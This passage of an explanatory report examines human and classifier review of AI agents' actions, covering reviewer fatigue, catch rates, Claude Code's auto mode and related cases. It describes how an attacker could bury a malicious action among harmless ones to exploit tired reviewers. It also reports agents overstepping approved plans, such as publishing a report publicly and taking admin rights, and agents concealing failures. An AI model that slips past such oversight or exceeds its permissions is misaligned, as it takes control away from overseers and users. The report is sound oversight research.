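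The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. The catch rate is the share of truly dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses. Auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

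| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both the tester and auto mode had to approve every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, only six more than auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in the session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits alarm fatigue, but fatigue during the session explains only a small part of the failure, because testers already missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Even if a break fully restored their attention to its early level, they would still miss most of them.

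Chance can't explain a rate this low. With 1,053 testers, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way. The design of the study raises more serious doubts:

- Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and the results support its decision to make auto mode the default.
- The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Some may have noticed the command and approved it because they assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage.
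- Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether they overlooked the danger or were reluctant to refuse anything.
- Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people. If less careful testers clicked through more prompts, some of the decline may reflect who they were.

Other features of the study may have made the task easier than real work. The command was clearly dangerous, while dangerous commands in practice may look routine. The testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

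The mammography study also planted cases without telling people when, which makes it a helpful comparison. Its radiologists found 70% of the cancers under normal working conditions, even though only about 1% of their patients had one. They were specialists whose job was to find cancer, while the testers had a coding task to finish and the prompts kept interrupting it. So 13.6% may be a fair estimate for people who approve commands while trying to get something else done, but it is probably not a limit on what human reviewers can do.

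In the first calculation for the example fleet, reviewers answered 90% of questions correctly and deferral stopped about 39 of 60 harmful actions a day. If reviewers caught only 13.6% and everything else stayed the same, deferral would stop about six a day.

### What Claude Code's users do with prompts

Anthropic also reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

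An approval rate of 97% doesn't show whether reviewers are careful. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands, and a reviewer who never reads a prompt will approve 100%. However, Anthropic points out that the same users reject the agent's plans much more often than its individual commands.

The settings people choose are stronger evidence that they find the prompts a burden:

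- A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.
- 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.
- By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that automatically allows some shell commands. This share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

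Many of these rules are broader than they look. A rule that allows any command starting with "python", for example, lets the agent run any program it can write in Python. Some people may use such rules only in isolated environments where mistakes do little harm. But users catch no dangerous commands in sessions that start without prompts. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, and people refuse 13.6% of the ones they are prompted about, users as a whole stop about 10%.

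Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. In the earlier article, it called auto mode "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully checks every action. Its experiment doesn't show how well such a person would do, because it measured ordinary testers who hadn't been asked to look for danger.

### When asking more makes an agent less safe

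If every question uses up some of the reviewer's attention, an agent can become less safe by asking more. Turan demonstrated this with the simulated reviewer described earlier, whose reliability depends on ℓ, the number of questions already answered:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

r(ℓ) is the probability that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, and C is the number of questions the reviewer can answer before tiring. As before, the slope is 0.02 and r_min is 20%. With C = 50, the reviewer catches everything up to the 50th question, 60% of dangerous actions after 70 questions, and 20% after 90.

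A risk score decides which of the agent's 125 actions go to the reviewer. This was the result for C = 50:

| | Share of actions the agent asks about | Dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Safest setting | 72% | 22% |
| Asking about everything | 100% | 39% |

At 72%, the agent asks 90 questions instead of 125. Some dangerous actions get through because their risk scores are too low to prompt a question, but the reviewer sees the others sooner, while less tired. If the agent asked even fewer questions, the dangerous actions it missed would outweigh the benefit of a less tired reviewer.

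Turan assumed this fatigue rather than measuring it. Any formula in which reliability falls steeply enough will produce a point beyond which more questions do harm. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue.

Anthropic's experiment, published two months later, suggests that the formula overestimates reviewers. Turan's simulated reviewer starts out catching every dangerous action and never catches fewer than 20%, even when exhausted. The testers caught about 17% when they were fresh. For people like these testers, changing the number of questions would make little difference, because more than 80% of dangerous actions would get through even if the agent asked so rarely that they never tired.

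An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones, with a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 questions. One version of the agent asks the reviewer about 88% of harmless actions, and the attack succeeds 40% of the time when hidden among 50 of them. Another version asks about only 26%, and the attack doesn't succeed until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions, after which the reviewer begins to tire. By about 250, the attack succeeds about 80% of the time, the highest rate it reaches against the first version. Asking less often therefore makes the attacker add more harmless actions but doesn't prevent the attack.

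### Fewer alarms, larger batches and shorter sessions

Cutting false alarms is the only remedy that helps with both fatigue and rarity, because reviewers get fewer questions and a larger share of them concern real dangers. If the example fleet's detector wrongly flagged 1% of familiar goals instead of 5%, each of four reviewers would receive about 27 questions a day instead of 86, and 45% of them would be real instead of 14%.

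A team may silence the wrong alarms. Security teams often rank alerts by how unusual an event is. *Cutting the Fuse* points out that this works badly against attackers who use a system's own legitimate commands, because their activity looks normal. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal would look normal too. Security teams' exceptions for false alarms also tend to accumulate and persist, as *The Exclusion Ratchet (2026)* describes. An operator could limit this by giving every exception an expiry date, after which somebody has to justify it again.

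Grouping changes lets an agent ask for review less often without leaving any out. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the reviewer all the changes together. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the agent groups 30 commands into each request. About one request in 34 then contains a dangerous command, instead of one in 1,000. But a reviewer who skims the 30 commands can approve a dangerous one along with the rest. The agent must also be able to undo the work, because it finishes the unit before anyone reviews it.

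Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and dividing long jobs among several reviewers. To keep every session in the example fleet under 50 questions, the operator would need at least seven sessions a day, which four reviewers could cover with two sessions each. This is easy to arrange, but it is unclear how long a break must be for attention to recover. In Anthropic's experiment, a perfect break could have raised the catch rate from about 5% to about 17% at most.

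A second reviewer could catch some of what the first one misses. If two people each refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands and their mistakes are independent, at least one will refuse about 25% of them. This doubles the work and still lets about three-quarters of dangerous commands through. Two reviewers who each catch 70%, like the radiologists, would together catch 91%. Adding a second reviewer therefore helps much more when reviewers are already reasonably attentive.

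Some obvious remedies have done badly in laboratory searches. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped people find rare targets was a short burst of images in which targets were common, with feedback after each answer. It also increased false alarms.

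### Planted test cases

Airports already do something similar with threat image projection, in which software adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to take remedial training.

Planted cases might also make screeners better at finding real threats. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls. One in ten of the ordinary images contained a T. When the team added 50 images that all contained a T, and showed the students the answer each time, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, and false alarms stayed rare.

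In the next experiment, 160 students looked for two letters, T and O. When all the planted images contained the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. When one letter appeared in only a fifth of the planted images, they improved only slightly at finding it.

The team then tracked the eye movements of 32 students, using planted images in which one letter appeared most often. The share of targets the students found rose from 68% to 76%, but they didn't search more thoroughly: with or without planted images, they looked at about 17 of the 24 items before deciding that there was no target. With planted images, they looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen most often. A final experiment suggested that the benefit came from making the target seem more common, not simply from the feedback.

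This is a serious limitation for deferral. An operator can plant requests to delete a database or publish a password, and reviewers may get better at noticing similar requests. But an operator can't plant an example of a goal that nobody has thought of, and the students didn't improve at all on the letter that never appeared in the planted images. Planting many kinds of danger might help, though Becker and colleagues didn't test that.

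Their students also saw a lot of planted images, one for every five ordinary ones in the first experiment. In the example fleet, that rate would add 69 planted requests and more than four and a half hours of work a day. The Boston hospital planted far fewer, one or two mammograms a week, and its radiologists still missed 30% of the cancers. A few planted cases can show how well reviewers are doing, but improving their performance may take many.

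CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, advises that short bursts of planted images, spaced further apart, work as well as a steady stream. It warns that planted images may not yet look real enough to convince screeners that threats are common. Planting a realistic text request is probably easier, because the operator can copy the format of a real one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases was no better than having two people read every scan, so an operator with enough staff may prefer a second reviewer.

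A planted request must never run, even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic's experiment ensured this by changing only the text on the screen. The hospital study blocked its fictitious patients from receiving an official diagnosis. Radiologists found out that a case was a test only if they tried to report it as abnormal, so most who missed a cancer got no feedback at the time. An operator that wants reviewers to learn from their mistakes would have to tell them about their misses too.

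### How declining attention shows in the data

This table lists signs that reviewers are losing attention, all of which an operator can record. Mitchell and colleagues propose most of them. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| What to record | Sign of declining attention | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | Falls while the approval rate stays the same | Reviewers recognize routine requests faster |
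| Time spent on complicated requests | No longer than on simple ones | The agent explains complicated requests well |
| Refusals | Become rarer over a session or over months | The agent proposes fewer bad actions |
| Requests for more information | Don't increase when the stakes rise | The agent already provides what reviewers need |
| Rules that skip review | Become more common or broader | Users have identified commands that are safe |
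| Planted dangerous requests | Reviewers approve more of them | The planted requests have become harder |

Planted requests give the clearest evidence, because the operator knows the right answer to each one. Suppose the example fleet's operator plants 16 a day, or four per reviewer, so that each reviewer has answered 80 after 20 working days. If a reviewer catches 80% of them, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 89%. This is accurate enough to identify a reviewer who approves almost everything, but not to rank four competent ones.

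Showing that attention declines during a session takes more data. The operator would need about 100 planted requests early in sessions and another 100 late in them to reliably detect a fall as large as the one in Anthropic's experiment, from 17% to 5%. At 16 requests a day across the team, that would take about two and a half weeks. A smaller decline would take longer to detect.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed test could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know that managers count their refusals may start refusing harmless requests so that they look careful.

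Inattentive approvals can also affect the agent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success in training, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make reviewers even less attentive. No experiment has yet shown this happening with approval prompts, but developers could guard against it by training only on approvals from reviewers who have recently caught most of their planted tests.

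## Making each approval a real decision

Planted tests can identify reviewers who have stopped paying attention. But a well-rested reviewer with only one request to consider can also make the wrong decision. They may lack information or expertise, benefit from approving the request, or trust the machine more than their own judgment.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives this sequence:

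1. The Waymo stopped. It was the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane next to it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane next to the Waymo.
5. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

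There was no crash. The car flagged the situation before acting, received an answer while it was still waiting, and obeyed, so three of the four steps worked. The fourth failed because the answer was wrong, and obeying it turned a safe stop into a traffic violation.

The NTSB has not yet explained the assistant's mistake. Senator Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither a missing licence nor a delay seems a very likely cause. Waymo told the senator that its overseas assistants need only a local licence, but this assistant worked in Michigan. The stop arms were also still out when the car drove off, so a delay of a fraction of a second wouldn't have changed the right answer.

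The assistant may not have had a good enough view. The NTSB hasn't described what was on the screen, but a flashing light can look dark in a still image, and the assistant may have inferred from four cars driving past the bus that it wasn't loading. The wording of the question may also have contributed to the mistake. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so nobody can tell from the "No" which part the assistant got wrong. If the car had asked separately whether the stop arms were out, it could have compared the answer with its own camera images.

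A wrong "No" is also much worse than a wrong "Yes", because it sends the car past children who may be crossing the road, while a wrong "Yes" delays an empty car by a minute. If a wrong "No" is 100 times as bad, the assistant should answer "No" only when the chance of active signals is below about 1%. The assistant's screen could account for this by offering "can't tell" as an answer that keeps the car where it is, or by asking for a second confirmation only for "No".

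The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary account in March 2026. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so the final report will probably appear in 2027. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that the agency is investigating another Waymo that passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March.

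Waymo's software itself had a similar fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a recall notice filed with the US road safety regulator a month before the Austin incident, describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again before it had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by mid-November 2025. But Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after that update. It is unclear how many of the violations involved a wrong answer from a person.

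Before relying on assistants, an operator needs to know how often they give wrong answers. Waymo told CBS News that its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week and handle them better than human drivers do, and five other vehicles passed the same bus in the Austin incident. These comparisons with ordinary drivers don't measure how often the assistants are wrong.

### Too little information or expertise

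The Austin assistant had to answer remotely a question that someone on the scene could have settled at a glance. People who review coding agents often have too much information instead of too little. Mitchell and colleagues describe how an agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and the fact that matters may be somewhere in the middle.

Asking the agent to explain itself helps less than one might expect, because its stated reasoning doesn't always match what caused its action, and some agents have concealed failures in their reports. Mitchell and colleagues add that users seldom study explanations in detail, and that an explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more. A reviewer therefore needs some evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account, such as the camera image, the list of files a command would delete, or the customer's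 original order.

Suppose an agent in the example fleet receives the goal "clear shelf 14" and has never cleared a shelf before. If it sends only "Unfamiliar goal, proceed?", the reviewer can do little more than guess. If it also sends the original order, a photograph of the shelf and a note that it plans to put everything in the waste container, the reviewer may notice that the customer wanted the goods moved.

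The right evidence helps only someone who can interpret it. Even experts rely too much on AI when a task is slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. Mitchell and colleagues also describe shortcuts that experienced developers take, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests.

This is a particular problem for unfamiliar goals, because a goal that is new to the agent is more likely than most to be new to the reviewer. With the costs used earlier, asking about the example fleet's flags is worthwhile only if the reviewer gets fewer than about 12% of them wrong. A reviewer who gets 5% of packing questions and 20% of chemical questions wrong should answer the packing questions and pass the others on. This requires a colleague who knows about chemicals, and a "pass it on" button that reviewers can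 use without it counting against their productivity.

### Cigna's doctors

A reviewer may have the necessary expertise but little reason to use it. In 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. PxDx compares each claim for payment with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. Claims that don't match the list go to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

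According to company documents, the doctors used this system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 rejections take 100 hours. At four minutes each, the time reviewers in the example fleet spend on a question, the same rejections would take 20,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 62 doctors for those two months. A former executive who helped develop the system said individual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

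Several incentives favoured quick signatures:

- Processing a rejection in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests in question.
- Every month, the doctors received a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. One had rejected 121,000 claims in two months.
- When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more rejections and save $2.4 million a year, or about $135 per rejection.
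- Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

The low appeal rate also hides mistakes. Even if every appeal succeeded, a company that counted only successful appeals as mistakes would conclude that at least 95% of its rejections were correct.

Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, did appeal after Cigna rejected his claim for a $350 vitamin D test that had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the rejection because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his file and decided that the test had been necessary. One case can't show how many of the other rejections were wrong.

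Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine tests, and that the review takes place after treatment, so no patient is denied care. In a later statement, Cigna said that most patients pay nothing extra when it rejects a claim, and that the system doesn't use AI or an algorithm.

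Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd granted part of Cigna's motion to dismiss and denied the rest, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Hilton (2025) explains in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that three of the patients couldn't challenge PxDx because Cigna had provided evidence that it hadn't used the system on their claims. But the judge let the patients pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members.

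Cigna's plan said a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued it met this requirement because doctors control the system. Drozd disagreed that the plan let an algorithm make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". His ruling interprets the plan and assesses the patients' allegations, so it doesn't settle how the doctors worked.

The case is far from a verdict. In August 2026, the two sides were finishing collecting evidence and asked for slightly later deadlines, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the patients could sue on behalf of everyone affected. A second class action over the same system is under way in Connecticut.

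Cigna's doctors signed rejections, whereas a reviewer in the example fleet would allow an agent to act. But an operator could easily recreate the same conditions by paying reviewers per answer, ranking them by speed and letting them approve requests in batches. The agents would still send every question to a reviewer, and the records would show that a qualified person had approved every action.

### Deference to the machine

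Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. A related tendency, anchoring, makes people more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues tested this on 27 radiologists. The radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested grade next to each. They believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

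| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, experience made almost no difference to the share of correct grades. When the suggestions were wrong, experience more than doubled that share, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. That group was small, so its exact figures are uncertain.

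Training in using AI doesn't seem to remove the problem. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose six written cases, with the option of reading a language model's advice. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate such advice critically. Half the doctors received the model's ordinary advice and scored about 85%. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored about 73%. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 24 percentage points.

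These results are discouraging for deferral, because an agent that flags a goal is more likely than usual to be wrong about it. If it also recommends an action, the reviewer sees that recommendation when it deserves the least trust. The agent could instead describe the situation and list the options without ranking them, but the reviewer would then lose the benefit of its correct recommendations.

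Automation bias probably doesn't explain the mistake in Austin. The Waymo had stopped and sent a question without suggesting an answer. Stopping seemed cautious, so an assistant who deferred to the car would have told it to stay where it was.

### Green's objection and the reply to it

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human review can do more harm than good. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on abilities that, according to research, people mostly lack, such as recognizing when an algorithm is wrong. Because the policies still reassure people that somebody will catch the mistakes, agencies can adopt algorithms that would otherwise seem too unreliable or controversial. If something goes wrong, the person who approved the decision may get the blame instead of those who built the algorithm or chose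 to use it.

If the former employees' accounts are accurate, the Cigna case fits the first part of this argument, because a doctor's signature made a mass rejection look like 300,000 medical judgments. The Austin case shows how blame could shift. On the facts of 12 January, the assistant made the mistake. But the company chose the wording of the question, what the assistant could see, and whether the car would obey a "No" that contradicted its cameras. The company's software had also driven past school buses for other reasons.

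Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then be able to review and reject the plan.

Defenders of human oversight reply that much of the evidence concerns badly designed oversight. Mitchell and colleagues agree that having a person present doesn't make oversight reliable, but they think developers and employers can do much to improve it. Following Sterz and colleagues, they argue that a reviewer must want to do the job well, be competent to do it and work somewhere that rewards careful review, unlike Cigna, whose scorecards rewarded speed.

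Some evidence supports this reply. The Boston radiologists caught 70% of the planted cancers during their normal work, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The tasks were too different to show how much of the gap came from working conditions. But the results suggest that an operator can't assume human review is either effective or useless, and has to test it in its own deployment.

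Supporters of oversight also rarely propose relying on it alone. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), an international group of more than 100 contributors, list oversight as one of ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Others include giving an agent as few permissions as possible and making sure people can interrupt it. An agent without permission to delete a database can't do so even if someone carelessly approves the deletion.

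Green's objection is strongest when an operator wouldn't risk running the agents without reviewers but has never measured how many dangerous requests the reviewers refuse. If the operator measures a catch rate of 13.6% and still considers the deployment safe, it must be relying on something other than the reviewers. If it considers the deployment unsafe, it shouldn't go ahead until the reviewers catch more dangerous requests.

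### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act turns some of the conditions for good oversight into legal duties. Under Article 14, companies that develop high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
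- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene or bring the system safely to a stop

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two qualified people generally have to confirm a match before anybody acts on it. Under Article 26, organizations that use a high-risk system must also assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

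These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. A coding agent or warehouse robot doesn't automatically count as high-risk, so many of the agents that ask for approval today may never fall under Article 14.

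The article addresses information, expertise and automation bias, but not the reviewer's incentives, and it sets no minimum time per decision or minimum catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules include little about whether people can realistically meet the requirements each time they decide. A company could give its reviewers a clear display, training and a stop button, but still expect a decision every few seconds.

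### Reviewing plans instead of single actions

Operators can change what reviewers look at, how much time they spend on it, in what order they see the information, and whom they work for. The main remedies address different causes of bad answers:

| Remedy | Problem it mainly addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review the agent's plan | A single action reveals little about its purpose | The agent may depart from the plan |
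| Sort requests by risk | Serious requests get too little time | The agent may misjudge the risk |
| Add deliberate friction | The reviewer defers to the machine | Reviews take longer, and people dislike it |
| Separate the reviewer from whoever gains | The reviewer has a reason to approve | The reviewer may know less about the job |

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to run single commands. People seem to engage much more with a plan, which is written in ordinary language and arrives before any work has begun. A user with four minutes to review a job of 100 commands can spend all four on the plan or 2.4 seconds on each command.

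The 39% does not measure how often users catch dangerous plans, though, since many users probably reject a plan because they prefer another approach. To show that reviewing plans makes an agent safer, someone would have to repeat Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

An agent can also start with a harmless plan and then depart from it. Anthropic describes two such cases from its own offices. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, it had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control. A reviewer could reasonably have approved either original plan. An automatic check of the individual actions stopped Claude both times.

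Plan review therefore works best with a rule for departures from the plan. The agent could ask again before using a tool, destination or permission that the approved plan doesn't mention. This would also help when the agent discovers only after starting work that information is missing, as often happened in HiL-Bench.

### Sorting requests by risk

A reviewer who gives every request the same attention gives too little to the serious ones. In the example fleet, 345 questions a day at four minutes each take 23 hours of work. If one question in ten concerns an irreversible action, reviewers could spend 12 minutes on each of those and three on each of the others, and the total would still be slightly under 23 hours.

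This works only if the operator can recognize serious requests in advance. An agent that doesn't understand an unfamiliar goal may also misjudge what is at stake, so the operator should sort requests by facts that don't depend on the agent's understanding. For example, a fixed rule could assign the top tier to every command that deletes data or transfers money, whatever reason the agent gives. The rule will miss some dangerous actions that use ordinary commands, and reviewers may trust the lower tier too much because it is labelled low-risk.

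### Deliberate friction

Friction means making the reviewer think before they can approve a request. Mitchell and colleagues describe several versions. The reviewer may have to record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or choose between alternatives instead of clicking "approve". For a serious request, they may have to state which assumption the approval depends on.

Experimental evidence suggests that this can reduce automation bias. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people make decisions with the help of a simulated AI. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the suggestion, or ask to see it. These three groups were less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

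Making reviewers wait isn't enough if they have nothing to think about. Forcing people to answer more slowly didn't help them find rare targets in the laboratory searches described earlier. Reviewers can also learn to answer prompts without thinking, for example by pasting the same sentence into every text box.

Friction also takes time. Adding a minute to every question would make the example fleet's agents wait much longer, as the staffing calculation showed. Adding the minute only to the one question in ten that concerns an irreversible action would raise the average review from four minutes to 4.1 and hardly change the wait.

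### Separating the reviewer from whoever gains

A person using a coding agent wants the job finished but also decides whether each step is safe. Mitchell and colleagues recommend assigning review to someone who doesn't benefit from approval, and removing targets that reward volume of output. In the example fleet, reviewers could report to a safety manager rather than to the manager whose bonus depends on the number of packages shipped.

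Having an independent reviewer approve a job can make the information problem worse. The person who ordered the job knows why it matters and what a good result looks like, but also gains if it goes ahead. The reviewer has no stake in it but may not know that "clear shelf 14" is a strange request. For serious actions, an operator could ask the person who ordered the job to confirm what they meant and the reviewer to decide whether the action is safe.

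A reviewer whose only job is to be careful may also refuse too much. Refusals hurt the people who need the work done, but not reviewers on a separate team. The operator therefore needs to check a sample of refusals as well as approvals.

### How long use erodes the skill that review needs

All of these remedies assume that the reviewer can recognize a bad action when they examine it properly. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this ability declines as people rely on AI. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". This loss develops over months or years and, unlike fatigue from a single session, doesn't go away after a break.

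Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in 1983, calling it an "irony of automation". A machine takes over the routine work and leaves the rare, difficult cases to a human operator. But the operator learned to handle difficult cases by doing routine work, so their skill fades while the cases left to them get harder. With AI agents, the effect may be worst among newcomers. Somebody who has always used an agent to write code may never learn enough to notice when the code is wrong, and an organization could eventually run out of people who can review it.

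The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues reviews other people's research and includes no experiment of its own. Some of the most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study of four Polish clinics. Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, both before and after the clinics introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the decline. It also measured how well doctors search for growths themselves, not how well they review a machine's decisions.

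Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, often as part of a long plan already in progress. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that adapting is impossible. Nobody has yet followed agent reviewers long enough to measure how their catch rate changes over the years.

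In response to the view that better tools will solve the problem, they agree that such tools would help but point out that a reviewer still needs to know the subject to use an explanation or a log. To preserve this knowledge, they propose, among other remedies, that reviewers regularly do the underlying task themselves without AI. They don't expect any single remedy to be enough.

Practice takes reviewers away from the queue. If the example fleet's four reviewers took turns spending half a day a week handling goals without an agent, only three would be on duty for a total of two days in each five-day week. Three reviewers can barely keep up with the fleet's questions, so the operator would need to hire a fifth. The extra salary appears in the budget immediately, but the loss of skill that practice prevents may take years to show.

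## Letting a second model answer in place of a person

A second AI model can answer an agent's question within seconds at any hour, which shortens queues and avoids reviewer fatigue. The companies behind two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, now let a model handle most approvals and leave the rest to people. However, the second model may misunderstand an unfamiliar goal in the same way as the agent.

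### Why approvals moved to a model

Both companies concluded that people were no longer really reviewing the prompts. Claude Code's users approved 97% of them, and many had switched them off. Similarly, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some Codex users switched to an unrestricted mode, while others wrote rules that were too broad or approved commands they didn't understand.

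Prompts also prevent long unattended runs. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and left him three sets of code changes to review. With manual approval, it would have stopped at the first prompt after he went home.

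### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Anthropic sorts each action the agent proposes as follows:

1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead without review.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also go ahead, because the user can check and undo them later.
3. Almost everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a classifier. This is a separate language model that blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.
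4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. Anthropic also removes the results of earlier actions, since a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. The classifier did worse when Anthropic left both in.

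The classifier runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower one that re-examines whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested both on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

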